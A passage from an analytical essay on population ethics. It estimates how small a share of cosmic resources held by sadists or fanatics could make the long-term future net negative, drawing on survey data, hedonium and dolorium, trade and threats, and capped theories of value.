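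In the second experiment, with 356 participants, the researchers varied the intensity of the feelings, using a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with mild feelings at −1 and +1. In the third, with 278 participants, they described mild suffering and mild happiness of exactly equal intensity, and told participants that the people in this world would consider an hour of each, taken together, to be neutral. They excluded the four participants who didn't accept this.

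| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required | Share required on an equal-weight view |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if falling in love | As if tortured | 76% | Depends on intensity |
| Extreme (+100) | Extreme (−100) | 72% | 50% |
| Mild (+1) | Extreme (−100) | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme (+100) | Mild (−1) | 62% | 1% |
| Mild (+1) | Mild (−1) | 65% | 50% |
| Mild, exactly equal intensity | Mild, exactly equal intensity | 62% | 50% |

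If each person uses the same resources, we can read a break-even share directly from these answers. A world that needs 76% happy people can have at most 24% unhappy ones. The experiment with equal intensities is the best guide to w, since it tries to remove differences in how strong the feelings are. The average answer there implies a w of about 1.6 and a break-even share of 38%. But participants disagreed, and 37% of them required only 50% or 51% happy people, which amounts to giving suffering and happiness equal weight.

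The rows with unequal intensities show that these numbers are weak evidence about w. Taken literally, the answer for mild happiness and extreme suffering implies a w of about 0.05, so that happiness matters twenty times as much as suffering. The answer for extreme happiness and mild suffering implies a w of about 160. Participants are more likely to have picked a comfortable majority and adjusted it slightly than to have multiplied numbers of people by intensities. If so, the 72% figure for the two extremes is also weak evidence about how participants would weigh agony against bliss at their limits.

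The answer also depends a lot on how researchers ask the question. In a later experiment, 157 participants rated how adding one extremely happy or extremely unhappy person would change a world of a million people with neutral lives. They thought the happy person would improve the world about as much as the unhappy person would worsen it, which suggests a w near 1. But in a pilot study by the same group, described in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, 172 people said how many happy people a new world would need before they would push a button to create it. Their answers came to roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one, or a break-even share of about 1%.

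Some people would not accept intense suffering in exchange for any amount of happiness. Caviola and colleagues cite a small pilot by Rozin and Royzman, who asked 14 people about a button that gives one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it, and no one would do so for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure went to more people instead of lasting longer, all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough. Tomasik surveyed 99 people about their own lives, and around 45% said they would not accept a minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years.

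These refusals are evidence that lexical intuitions are common, but a person may refuse to press a button because they think it is wrong to hurt someone without consent, even if the resulting world would be better. The same worry applies to the pilot that found a ratio of 100 to 1. The break-even share depends on how good the outcome is, so asking people how good a world is would be more relevant than asking what they would do.

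The surveys also involve populations that are small by cosmic standards. When Caviola and colleagues asked about larger ones, people preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 but 1 billion happy people to 10 billion, even though the researchers had told them there would be no overpopulation. They also preferred smaller unhappy populations, and this preference grew stronger as the numbers increased. People who think this way might put w close to 1 for a village and far higher for a galaxy.

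The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two experts evaluate the study. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Reinstein calls the study a strong start but wants follow-up work before drawing confident conclusions about people's intuitions in general. He reports that one evaluator raised concerns that might make any such survey less meaningful. Even a perfect survey would only measure how people weigh suffering against happiness, which is indirect evidence about how they ought to weigh it.

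### Counting one intuition twice

Suppose someone says it would take at least ten minutes of bliss to make up for a minute of torture. That answer could reflect the intensity of torture, the moral weight of suffering, or both. The table assumes that a minute of bliss takes the same energy as a minute of torture, so the ratio of their intensities can be used for D/H. It also assumes that all other inputs are equal.

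| How the estimate treats her answer | D/H | w | r | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it reflects intensity | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9.1% |
| All of it reflects moral weight | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Part of it reflects each | 5 | 2 | 10 | 9.1% |
| All of it enters both inputs | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.99% |

The last row is wrong because she never said that it takes a hundred minutes of bliss to outweigh a minute of torture. This error can make a future that is good overall look bad. Suppose malevolent holders have 5% of resources and benign holders have the rest, and an all-benign future is worth 1. With the correct r of 10, the total is 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. With r at 100, it is 0.95 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05.

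Survey results make it easy to count intensity twice. The first experiment by Caviola and colleagues found that about three happy people were needed for each unhappy one, but the researchers note that participants may have thought torture was more intense than love. Setting w to 3, and also setting D/H to 3 because torture seems so intense, gives an r of 9 and a break-even share of 10%, but the participants' answer was about 25%. It would be better to take w from the experiment that held intensity equal. Even then, the weight people give to mild feelings may be too low for extreme ones.

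The first three rows of the table have the same break-even share, but new evidence would affect them differently. If research showed that designed minds could feel pleasure as intensely as pain, D/H would fall to 1. The break-even share would then rise to 50% in the first row and 33% in the third, but stay at 9.1% in the second.

Trades between hedonium and dolorium depend on both D/H and w, so Knutsson would rather sort people by more familiar choices, such as whether to prevent one person's daylong torture or add pleasant days to the end of other people's lives. These choices avoid the issue of energy, but people's answers still depend on both intensity and moral weight unless the question fixes the intensities.

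It may not be possible to completely separate the amount of suffering from the weight it gets. Knutsson's 2016 essay cites the philosopher James Griffin, who thought that judging that some happiness is as large as some unhappiness is sometimes the same as being indifferent to having both. If so, a person who seems to give suffering extra weight may simply see more suffering in the same experience than someone else does. Both could then say that they give equal weight to happiness and suffering, and they would disagree about D/H instead of w. An estimate based on such judgements should therefore use a single number for (D/H) × w.

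## What each side would actually do with its resources

Even with D/H and w fixed, the break-even share could be almost anything, because r also depends on how each side uses its resources. If D/H and w are both 1, r equals u_m divided by u_b. Both u_m and u_b are fractions of a maximum that nobody has come near, so estimating them means asking what the owners of galaxies would want.

### Spare galaxies

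If the roughly 8 billion people alive today divided the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally, each would get about two and a half. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* guesses that most people would be happy with "a galaxy or two" for selfish purposes, and that a frugal few could manage with one solar system. Someone who needed one galaxy would have 60% of their share to spare, or 20% if they needed two.

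How these spare resources are used could matter a great deal for u_b, since one person can't feel a galaxy's worth of pleasure. Forethought argues that they might go to good causes because selfish wants usually weaken as people satisfy them, while someone who wants to help others can go on doing so with little loss of satisfaction. The people who decide how to use the cosmos may be millions or billions of times richer than people today, so even a weak wish to do good could lead them to devote almost all of their spending to it.

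Forethought doubts that this will happen reliably, because some selfish wants never weaken. A person might want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or build ever more shrines to himself. Wealth hasn't made today's billionaires very generous either. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

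Selfishness alone doesn't imply a low u_b. Blissful copies would contain a lot of happiness, but shrines and collected galaxies would contain none. Some unselfish aims also produce little happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalists who would want to keep most of the cosmos as an eternal nature preserve.

### How far ordinary good use falls short

Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that value per unit of resources is fat-tailed applies to people who do use their galaxies for something good. If value adds up across regions of space, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. It might be a planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The same matter could be used in so many ways that a pleasant use chosen for other reasons would probably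 yield far less value. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that being unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed doesn't remove the problem, since averaging a thin-tailed distribution with a fat-tailed one gives a fat-tailed one.

Bostrom estimates that an average star could support about 10¹⁰ biological humans, or enough computing for 10²⁵ simulated minds. If a simulated life is as good as a biological one, a civilisation of biological people gets 10⁻¹⁵ of the value that the same stars could produce by running simulated minds. Its u_b would be lower still, because hedonium would produce more pleasure per joule than simulated human lives.

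A future could also fall short by failing in one respect. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which the future's value is the product of independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each with a random score between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but with five factors the expected value of the product is about 0.03. The median future has a value of about 0.009, less than a fiftieth of the 0.48 at the 99.9th percentile. Nobody knows how many real factors there are or whether they are independent, so the model shows how losses can multiply but doesn't give an estimate of u_b.

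Some of these failures would be hard to notice from the inside. A free and rich society might ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. It might treat digital minds as property and never ask how much better their lives could be. Even if everyone accepted classical utilitarianism, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Forethought compares this to several people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

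In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, he has since raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. Using this expected value as u_b would be a mistake. A 5% chance of the best future and a 95% chance of a nearly worthless one average out to about 5%, but in the nearly worthless future, u_b would be close to zero and a tiny malevolent share could outweigh everything good.

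### Weak benevolence and personal hedonism

Shulman is more optimistic about benign holders because he only asks whether there would be more hedonium than dolorium. He thinks weak benevolence could be enough for that, and so could the hedonism of agents who turn themselves into hedonium or split off copies that do. If benign holders with 99% of resources put a thousandth of their holdings into hedonium, u_b is at least 0.001, provided their other activities do no net harm. Malevolent holders with the other 1% would have to put almost 10% of their holdings into dolorium to match that.

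This is compatible with Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument, because a future that loses 99.9% of its potential value can still have a positive total. The main question is whether anyone would make hedonium.

Personal hedonism may be a weak motive for creating the best possible experiences. Forethought points out that people might reasonably prefer not to become machines for producing good experiences. The best experiences might also be so alien that nobody could have them and remain recognisably the same person. Someone who acts only out of self-interest would have no reason to create them for other minds. A comment under Shulman's post objects that competition favours reproduction over pleasure, but this objection is weaker if owners have secure rights to their galaxies from the start and don't have to compete to keep them.

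Trade is a better reason to expect hedonium. In an example from Forethought, most people have common-sense values that the Milky Way alone could satisfy, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, the utilitarians take every other galaxy, and both get nearly everything they want. If the utilitarians make hedonium, u_b rises from almost 0 to almost 1.

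Anyone else with unlimited uses for galaxies could buy in the same market, including collectors, shrine builders and people who want to create suffering, unless the sellers or the law refuse them. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about one in 100 of the people whose wants grow in proportion to resources. The other 99 would bid for the spare galaxies too. Trade among these buyers achieves less, because each wants every galaxy for a different purpose.

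### What different sadists want

*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in some contexts. The definition includes people who take no pleasure in the suffering but think it fair. It excludes behaviour that only looks sadistic. For example, a bullfight spectator may feel no empathy for the bull and simply enjoy an impressive performance, in which case he might enjoy it as much with a mechanical bull that felt nothing. The Center for Reducing Suffering observes that cruel entertainment has no victims as long as it remains fictional.

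Buhler describes several kinds of sadism, which can overlap:

- Unconditional sadism is a wish for suffering whatever the context. The closest human examples are criminals who torture strangers and keep inventing new methods.
- Retributive and tribal sadism is directed at wrongdoers or enemies, as in public torture.
- Spiteful sadism is a wish for the distress that comes from a frustrated goal. An example is a person who eats more meat because it upsets a vegetarian.
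- Everyday sadism includes ruining a stranger's video game or posting flashing images to trigger seizures in people with epilepsy.

Most of these people want a particular kind of victim. A player who ruins a game wants to annoy another player, and might not be interested in dolorium, a block of computing matter in extreme pain, because it has no plans he could spoil. A spiteful holder of resources needs victims with goals, and so with memory and foresight, which a designer of dolorium would leave out to save energy.

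Enjoyment also requires attention. Buhler suggests that people evolved a desire to see how a punishment affects its target because it helped them deter exploitation. A holder who has to watch each victim will run out of time long before he has used all his galaxies. He could copy himself as well as his victims, but the copies of himself would use energy, and their enjoyment would count as happiness.

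*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* contrasts sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, with fanatics, who may believe that inflicting it on wrongdoers is morally good. A fanatic doesn't need to witness the suffering to achieve his aim, so the amount he seeks to inflict isn't limited by how much he can pay attention to.

### Why a punisher might not build dolorium

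A person who wants the guilty to suffer has a reason not to build dolorium, because a mind created only to feel pain is innocent and hurting it would not be punishment. The punisher needs minds that he regards as guilty, and he may also want them to know why they are suffering. They must therefore have memories, a sense of who they are and some understanding of the accusation.

Ordinary retribution also has an upper limit, because a punishment that matches a finite offence eventually ends. According to research that Buhler cites, people who set a punishment pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it deters future harm.

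Fanatics may drop this limit. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey in which a quarter of participants said that at least 7% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, though answers to such abstract questions are unreliable. Seven percent of the 8 billion people alive is 560 million. On Bostrom's figures, simulating that many minds would take less than 10⁻¹⁶ of the computing power a single star could support. Making them suffer forever would be an atrocity larger than any in history, but a holder who stopped at that number would have a u_m of practically zero, even if he owned only one galaxy.

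His demand for victims could grow in three ways. Members of a fanatical movement may compete to prove their loyalty by widening the definition of an enemy and demanding harsher punishments, which the essay calls a purity spiral. He might also regard copies of an enemy as guilty and make as many as he can. Or he might want the punishment to last forever. No finite store of energy allows that, but he could use every joule to prolong the punishment. According to the essay, fanatics are probably more likely than other people to pursue their aims without limit.

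Even then, the punisher runs whole minds. If a whole mind in agony produces a hundredth as much suffering per joule as dolorium, his u_m can't exceed 0.01. Only someone who wants as much suffering as possible, no matter who feels it, has a reason to put all his spare resources into dolorium.

### Defence, comfort and paradise

A malevolent holder can't spend everything on suffering, because it also has to defend itself. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that North Korea spends about 25% of its economic output on its military and nuclear programme, while many European democracies have often spent less than 2%. If malevolent and benign owners of galaxies spent in the same proportions, defence would reduce u_m by a quarter and u_b by 2%, so r would fall by only about 23%. Defence would have to take more than 90% of malevolent budgets to reduce r tenfold. According to the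 essay, defence may become much easier than attack, especially after space settlement, so a small holder might need to spend much less on it.

One ruler's comfort would take a trivial share of the resources, but a paradise for his followers might take more. In one of the essay's scenarios, fanatics misread their religion as an instruction to build both heaven and hell. Apparently no serious theologian has recommended this, and most believers would probably call it blasphemy. If the fanatics put equal energy into each, with the same kind of minds in both and D/H and w at 1, the happiness would cancel the suffering and u_m would be zero. With w at 10, heaven would need ten times as much energy as hell to cancel the suffering.

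A person trying to make scripture literally true might choose very different proportions. Two hadiths the essay cites put 100 or even 1,000 people in hell for each person in paradise. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed would be able to see the damned suffer and would rejoice in it. A hell that copied this would need people watching, and their happiness would lower u_m a little.

### When the two efficiencies cancel

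The table below assumes that D/H and w are both 1 and that the two sides together hold all resources. In the first row, benign holders leave half their resources idle and use the other half for happy digital lives that yield a hundredth as much happiness per joule as hedonium, which gives a u_b of 0.005. In the second row, they put a tenth of their resources into hedonium and use the rest for things that involve no feeling.

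The punisher spends a quarter of his resources on defence, a quarter on monuments and half on copies of his enemies. These copies suffer a hundredth as much per joule as dolorium does. The maximiser also spends a quarter on defence but turns the rest into dolorium.

| Benign side | Punisher (u_m = 0.005) | Maximiser (u_m = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary happy lives (u_b = 0.005) | r = 1, m* = 50% | r = 150, m* = 0.66% |
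| A tenth as hedonium (u_b = 0.1) | r = 0.05, m* = 95% | r = 7.5, m* = 12% |

In the top left cell, both sides are extremely but equally inefficient, so a malevolent share of 1% would take away only 2% of the value of an all-benign future. In the top right cell, the benign side does the same as before, but the 1% malevolent share now makes the future's total value negative (0.99 − 1.5 = −0.51).

A very low u_b doesn't by itself imply a low break-even share. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the very worst experiences are far worse than most others, and the very best far better. A punisher who insists on real enemies therefore forgoes the worst uses of matter, just as a benign holder who insists on ordinary lives forgoes the best. The danger is greatest when only the malevolent side optimises its use of resources.

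A few maximisers can also cause more suffering than all the punishers. If maximisers own 1% of malevolent resources and punishers own the rest, average u_m is about 0.0125, and the maximisers cause 60% of the suffering. If u_b is 0.005, the break-even share falls from 50% to 29%. An estimate based on what a typical sadist or fanatic wants would miss the maximisers' effect.

### Buying off the malevolent side

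Benign holders could offer malevolent ones resources in return for doing no harm. When r is 150, a galaxy in malevolent hands does as much harm as 150 benign galaxies do good, so there is a net gain if benign holders give up fewer than 150 galaxies to make one harmless. Suppose malevolent holders own 0.5% of resources, which makes the total value 0.995 − 0.75 = 0.245. If they agree to use all their holdings harmlessly in return for another 0.5%, the total rises to 0.99.

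Trade works only if the malevolent holder also wants something besides suffering. A person with a mild taste for cruelty and many other interests might take the deal, though he may already have more galaxies than he can use and prefer a planet close to Earth or a famous work of art. A pure maximiser of suffering would gain nothing from a galaxy he had promised to use harmlessly. Trade therefore removes the least committed holders first and leaves those with the highest u_m.

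*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics will often refuse such deals. They hold some values sacred and won't trade them for any amount of anything else, and they see compromise as betrayal. Offers of payment can even make them more hostile. Their aims also leave little room for arrangements that suit everyone. In the essay's example, nothing could satisfy both Jews and Nazis, whose ideology required eliminating Jews. Some fanatics might regard hedonium as an abomination and object to what benign holders do even within the benign holders' own territory.

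History offers some evidence that fanatics make deals. The same essay notes that Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years before Hitler broke their pact, which suggests that keeping an agreement may be harder than reaching one. Forethought thinks superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break. This would solve the problem of trust, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks stopping the punishment is a sin. The essay's examples of sacred values mostly concern holy places, land and surrender, so they are indirect evidence of how a fanatic would act if he were secure in his own galaxy and could get something in return for making the punishment shorter or milder.

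A standing offer to pay also gives people without cruel aims a reason to pretend to have them.

### Threats to create suffering

Forethought describes Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he agrees or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. If Alice would have mistreated the animals anyway, giving her resources to stop would be an ordinary trade and would leave things better by Bob's standards. Bob may not be able to tell whether she is making a threat or offering a trade.

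Carried-out threats need their own term in the formula because the people who make them may not want suffering at all. Let e be the share of all resources that goes into carrying out threats, and r_e the harm done by each unit of it, relative to the good done by a benign unit. The total becomes:

b − r × m − r_e × e

A threatener has a reason to choose dolorium that a punisher lacks. He wants to frighten his target as much as possible while using few resources, and if the target cares about suffering, it doesn't matter who suffers. If resources used this way produce 75% of the greatest possible suffering, u_b is 0.005, and D/H and w are both 1, then r_e is 150. If 0.1% of all resources went into carrying out threats, the suffering would cancel about 15% of the value of an all-benign future. In the top left cell of the table, the break-even share would fall from 50% to about 42%, with no change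 in the malevolent holders' behaviour.

The size of e depends on how often targets refuse threats and how often the other side then carries them out. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that people find fanatics' threats easier to believe than moderate leaders' threats. A believable threat may succeed and cause no suffering, but it still lowers b. Forethought isn't sure that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

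### Hedonium and dolorium in the same futures

A commenter on Shulman's post argued that hedonium and dolorium tend to occur in the same futures. Factions that want hedonium would attract threats of dolorium, and if nobody powerful cares about pleasure or pain, neither material has much use. If the commenter is right, u_b and e rise together.

This link doesn't have to cancel the benefit of making hedonium. Suppose u_b rises from 0.005 to 0.1, which lowers r_e from 150 to 7.5. If e increases tenfold in response, from 0.1% to 1%, carried-out threats cancel 7.5% of the value of an all-benign future instead of 15%. The cancelled share would rise only if e increased more than twentyfold.

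The link is also weaker than the comment suggests, because people can care about suffering without wanting hedonium. A civilisation of compassionate people who live ordinary lives is just as vulnerable to threats of torture, and because its u_b is low, it has much less happiness to offset any torture its enemies carry out.

Nobody in the thread answered the follow-up question of whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. One reason to expect more threats is that a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out, while a successful promise has to be kept. But this also means that successful promises produce hedonium, while successful threats produce no dolorium. If rivals make 100 threats and carry out five, while ten equally large promises succeed and are kept, there is twice as much hedonium as dolorium.

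Promises are useful in fewer cases than threats, because a faction that wants hedonium can usually make it with the resources it would have traded for it. The faction gains from a trade only if the other side values what it receives more than what it gives up. For example, a group that wants a particular planet might offer to fill a distant galaxy with hedonium in exchange. Such a deal requires trust, and according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, people have more reason to believe a fanatic's threats than a fanatic's promises of help. Dealings between hedonists and fanatics would therefore probably involve more threats than promises.

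## How limits on total value change the result

The break-even formula assumes that the billionth galaxy of happiness adds as much value as the first. Many people doubt that value works this way. If more happiness eventually adds almost nothing, while more suffering keeps making things worse, a small malevolent share could make the future net negative even when r is 1.

### Why some people want a limit

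On a linear view, the greatest value a civilisation can achieve grows in proportion to its resources. Total hedonistic utilitarianism is the standard example. On a capped view, value can approach a fixed limit but never pass it. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which value grows faster than resources, because anyone who held one would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner.

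The main attraction of a cap is that it avoids some strange conclusions about gambles. Suppose the small, happy civilisation that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "common-sense utopia" stays around one star. The affectable universe has about 10²² stars, so on a linear view this society has at most about 10⁻²² of the value of the best future. A 0.001% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would then be at least 10¹⁷ times as good as the certain utopia, yet most people would choose the utopia.

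Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a linear view only ranks outcomes and prospects, so someone could accept it and still follow a rule against such gambles. Even so, they admit that ranking the gamble so highly itself seems wrong.

### Adding good and bad jointly or separately

A cap can apply to good and bad in two ways. Under joint aggregation, we subtract the total bad from the total good and then cap the result. Under separate aggregation, we cap each total before subtracting.

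In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, a society can produce either 10 units of good and 1 of bad, or 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose x units of good or bad count for 1 − exp(−x/2), which never exceeds 1. On joint aggregation, the first option is worth as much as 9 units of good, or 0.99, and the second is worth 0.92. On separate aggregation, the first is worth only 0.99 − 0.39 = 0.60, so the second is better, because the first option's extra 5 units of good add much less value than its unit of bad takes away.

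Joint aggregation, which Forethought's capped utilitarianism uses, doesn't change the break-even share. In 1983, the philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed a related view on which each extra life matters less as the population grows. According to *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, such views multiply a population's level of wellbeing by a function of its size. If that level is the average, they don't change the break-even share either.

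### A limit on the value of the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural capped view limits the value of the universe as a whole. The part we can observe is tiny compared with the rest, so there are very likely a vast number of alien civilisations. Humanity would then add very little to the total, and because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, such a view is close to linear in practice.

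But it can still change r. Forethought notes in *Beyond Existential Risk* that someone with such a view would care much more about losses than gains. Suppose we aggregate good and bad separately with the same kind of exponential curve, and that aliens have already brought the universe 90% of the way to the limit on good and 50% of the way to the limit on bad. An extra unit of good then counts for a tenth as much as the first unit, and an extra unit of bad for half as much. This raises r from 1 to 5 and lowers the break-even share from 50% to 17%. If bad has no limit, r is 10 and the break-even share is 9.1%.

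If aliens mostly suffer, and total good and total bad both have limits, the effect reverses. Nobody knows how aliens live, so limits of this kind add an unknown to the estimate.

### A limit on the difference humanity makes

A cap low enough to matter in practice has to apply to the difference humanity makes and ignore what happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that views with such a cap violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level.

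Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. Plan A adds 5 in both cases, so the universe ends up at 5 or 15. Plan B adds 16 in the first case and subtracts 5 in the second, so the universe ends up at 16 or 5. Plan B has the same chance of 5 and otherwise gives 16 instead of 15. But someone who counts no gain as more than 6 would choose plan A, because they would value it at 5 on average and plan B at only 0.5.

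### One part in 10²²

Even with this problem set aside, separate aggregation makes a very good future hard to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the limit on good, and that bad has the same weight and limit as good. They imagine a civilisation that fills all 10²² stars but uses one part in 10²² of its resources, equivalent to one star, for bad instead of good. That is enough to bring the bad halfway to its limit. Even if the good is worth nearly 1, the total is only about 0.5, so the future is no longer "mostly great".

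In a note to an essay in the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill (2025) compares the fraction to a world with $400 trillion in wealth spending less than a ten-millionth of a cent on bad things. The correct amount is about four millionths of a cent, but the difference hardly affects the point.

The result is about lost potential. With equal limits, a future with one star of suffering is still worth about half as much as the best future, which makes it much better than extinction.

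### A worked example

A less extreme cap makes it easier to see how the two thresholds come apart. Let r be 1, let the two sides hold all resources, and let a share x of resources count for:

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x/k), with k = 0.001

Benign holders would get 63% of the way to the limit with 0.1% of resources, and 99.995% with 1%. If the same function applies to both sides, the total is f(1 − m) − f(m). For small m, the first term is almost exactly 1, so the total is close to exp(−m/k). The total falls to half when m is k × ln 2, or 0.07%. It reaches zero only at 50%, because f always rises with x, so the side with more resources always counts for more.

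Now suppose that good has a limit but bad does not, so the disvalue is m/k. Bad initially counts at the same rate as good, but each additional unit of bad counts as much as the first. The total is close to 1 − m/k, which becomes negative once the malevolent share passes 0.1%.

The table shows the total as a fraction of the value of an all-benign future.

| Malevolent share | Linear | Joint, capped | Separate, both capped | Separate, only good capped |
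|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.07% | 0.9986 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | −9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −499 |

On separate aggregation, small malevolent shares greatly reduce the future's value under either a symmetric or an asymmetric cap, but they make it net negative only under the asymmetric one. Even under the symmetric cap, a malevolent share of 1% removes 99.995% of the future's value, and at 10% the total is positive by only about 10⁻⁴⁴.

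The value of k affects the asymmetric threshold much more than the symmetric one. If one star of common-sense utopia reaches half the limit on good, k is about 1.4 × 10⁻²². If there is no limit on bad, suffering that filled fewer than two stars would then outweigh everything good in the universe.

An asymmetric cap also changes which inputs matter. If benign holders become ten times less efficient, r rises from 1 to 10, and the break-even share falls from 50% to 9.1% on a linear view or with a symmetric cap. If only good is capped, the break-even share stays at 0.1%, because benign holders have so many resources that they still nearly reach the limit. In that case, making malevolent holders ten times less efficient would raise the break-even share to 1%.

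### Incidental suffering under separate caps

The linear formula subtracts incidental suffering from the good that benign holders do before comparing the two sides. With separate caps, we can't always subtract first. Suppose benign holders own everything and use 99% of their resources for pleasure, while the other 1% goes into equally intense pains in the same lives. If we count whole lives, every life is good and the future is worth almost exactly 1. If we count individual experiences, the future is worth 0.00005 with both sides capped and −9 with only good capped.

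An estimate that uses separate caps therefore requires a definition of what counts as one good or one bad. On a linear view, this definition doesn't affect the total, as long as the value of a life is the sum of the values of its experiences.

### When the two limits are slightly different

The threshold is 50% only if the limits on total good and total bad are equal. In the next table, k stays at 0.001 and good and bad start out at the same rate, but the limit on total bad varies.

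| Limit on bad, relative to the limit on good | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 0.26% |
| 2 | 0.14% |
| No limit | 0.1% |

Raising the limit on bad by only 10% lowers the threshold almost as far as removing the limit. Anyone who relies on equal limits to keep the threshold high therefore needs a reason to think that the limit on bad is no higher than the limit on good.

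Moorhouse and MacAskill reject a much lower limit on total bad than on total good because of what it implies about adding a mixture of many bads and a few goods to an empty world. At first, the mixture makes the world worse. But once the total bad nears its limit, adding more of the same mixture makes the world better, because further bads barely count while further goods still do.

The result also depends on whether the moral weight w is applied before or after the cap. If suffering counts twice as much as happiness, doubling it before applying the cap gives a threshold of 33%, while doubling it afterwards gives 0.07%. Two people could therefore agree that w is 2 and that both sides have a cap, and still reach thresholds that differ by a factor of almost 500.

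### Whether suffering has a limit

Forethought argues against a limit on how bad an outcome can be with a case it calls "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which the whole solar system will support beings who live long lives of excruciating suffering. A new technology would either make this hell ten times as large or end civilisation painlessly before the hell begins. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The essay says below 10%, which seems to swap the probabilities of the two outcomes.) If the smaller hell were close to the limit, even a slight chance of a painless end would justify risking the larger hell, which seems wrong.

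When we aggregate good and bad separately, a limit on bad can even make adding far more agony than happiness count as an improvement. In the worked example with both sides capped, suppose 2 billion galaxies contain only agony and the other 18 billion are empty. Filling all but one of the empty galaxies with agony would add less than 10⁻⁴³ to the disvalue, while filling the last one with hedonium would add about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the value, so the universe would count as better overall. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a similar problem for joint aggregation. In a world close to the lower limit, it could be worth taking a coin flip between vastly more suffering and enough happiness to cancel the existing suffering.

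Ordinary intuitions also seem to treat good and bad differently. The people Caviola and colleagues surveyed didn't want happy populations to keep growing, but they minded unhappy populations more the larger they got. This is some evidence for an asymmetric cap, though people may find it hard to picture such large populations.

The main argument against an asymmetric cap is that it tends to make extinction better than survival. Forethought calculates that, if a common-sense utopia is close to the limit on good, humanity's survival would be bad in expectation if there were more than a one in 10²² chance that all resources go towards producing as much bad as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that extinction may not be better if aliens would then settle our part of the universe and be even more likely to use it badly.

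An asymmetric cap also means that benign holders cannot compensate for large amounts of suffering. In the worked example, malevolent holders with slightly more than 0.1% of resources would make the total negative even if benign holders got a million times as much happiness from every joule. The result is close to a lexical view, except that happiness can still make up for smaller amounts of suffering.

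Moorhouse and MacAskill don't endorse capped views, but they think the least implausible kind is perhaps one that adds up goods and bads separately and has no meaningful lower limit. This kind also has the lowest break-even share. Forethought concludes that if good has a limit and bad does not, the overall value is likely negative when different groups divide the universe and some of them produce bads.

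### Objections to any cap

Capped views violate separability because they make what is best today depend on how well ancient societies or alien civilisations fared, which Forethought finds absurd. Capping only the difference humanity makes avoids the dependence on alien civilisations but conflicts with stochastic dominance.

Joint aggregation has another problem, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "scale tipping". Suppose a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel out some larger number of galaxies of goods. Adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would then turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Similarly, under the joint cap in the worked example, the future keeps at least half its value until the malevolent share reaches 49.97%, then loses the rest by 50%. Hurka's approach avoids this if it uses average wellbeing, since one more happy planet barely changes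 the average across millions of galaxies.

Raising the limit eases many of these problems, but it also makes the view closer to linear. If k is 10 instead of 0.001, even using all the resources in the universe would get less than a tenth of the way to the limit. If only good is capped, the break-even share is then about 49%.

Avoiding the linear view's gambles also has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas (2024) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory for valuing uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any guaranteed good for a tiny chance of something enormously better. A timid theory allows us to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

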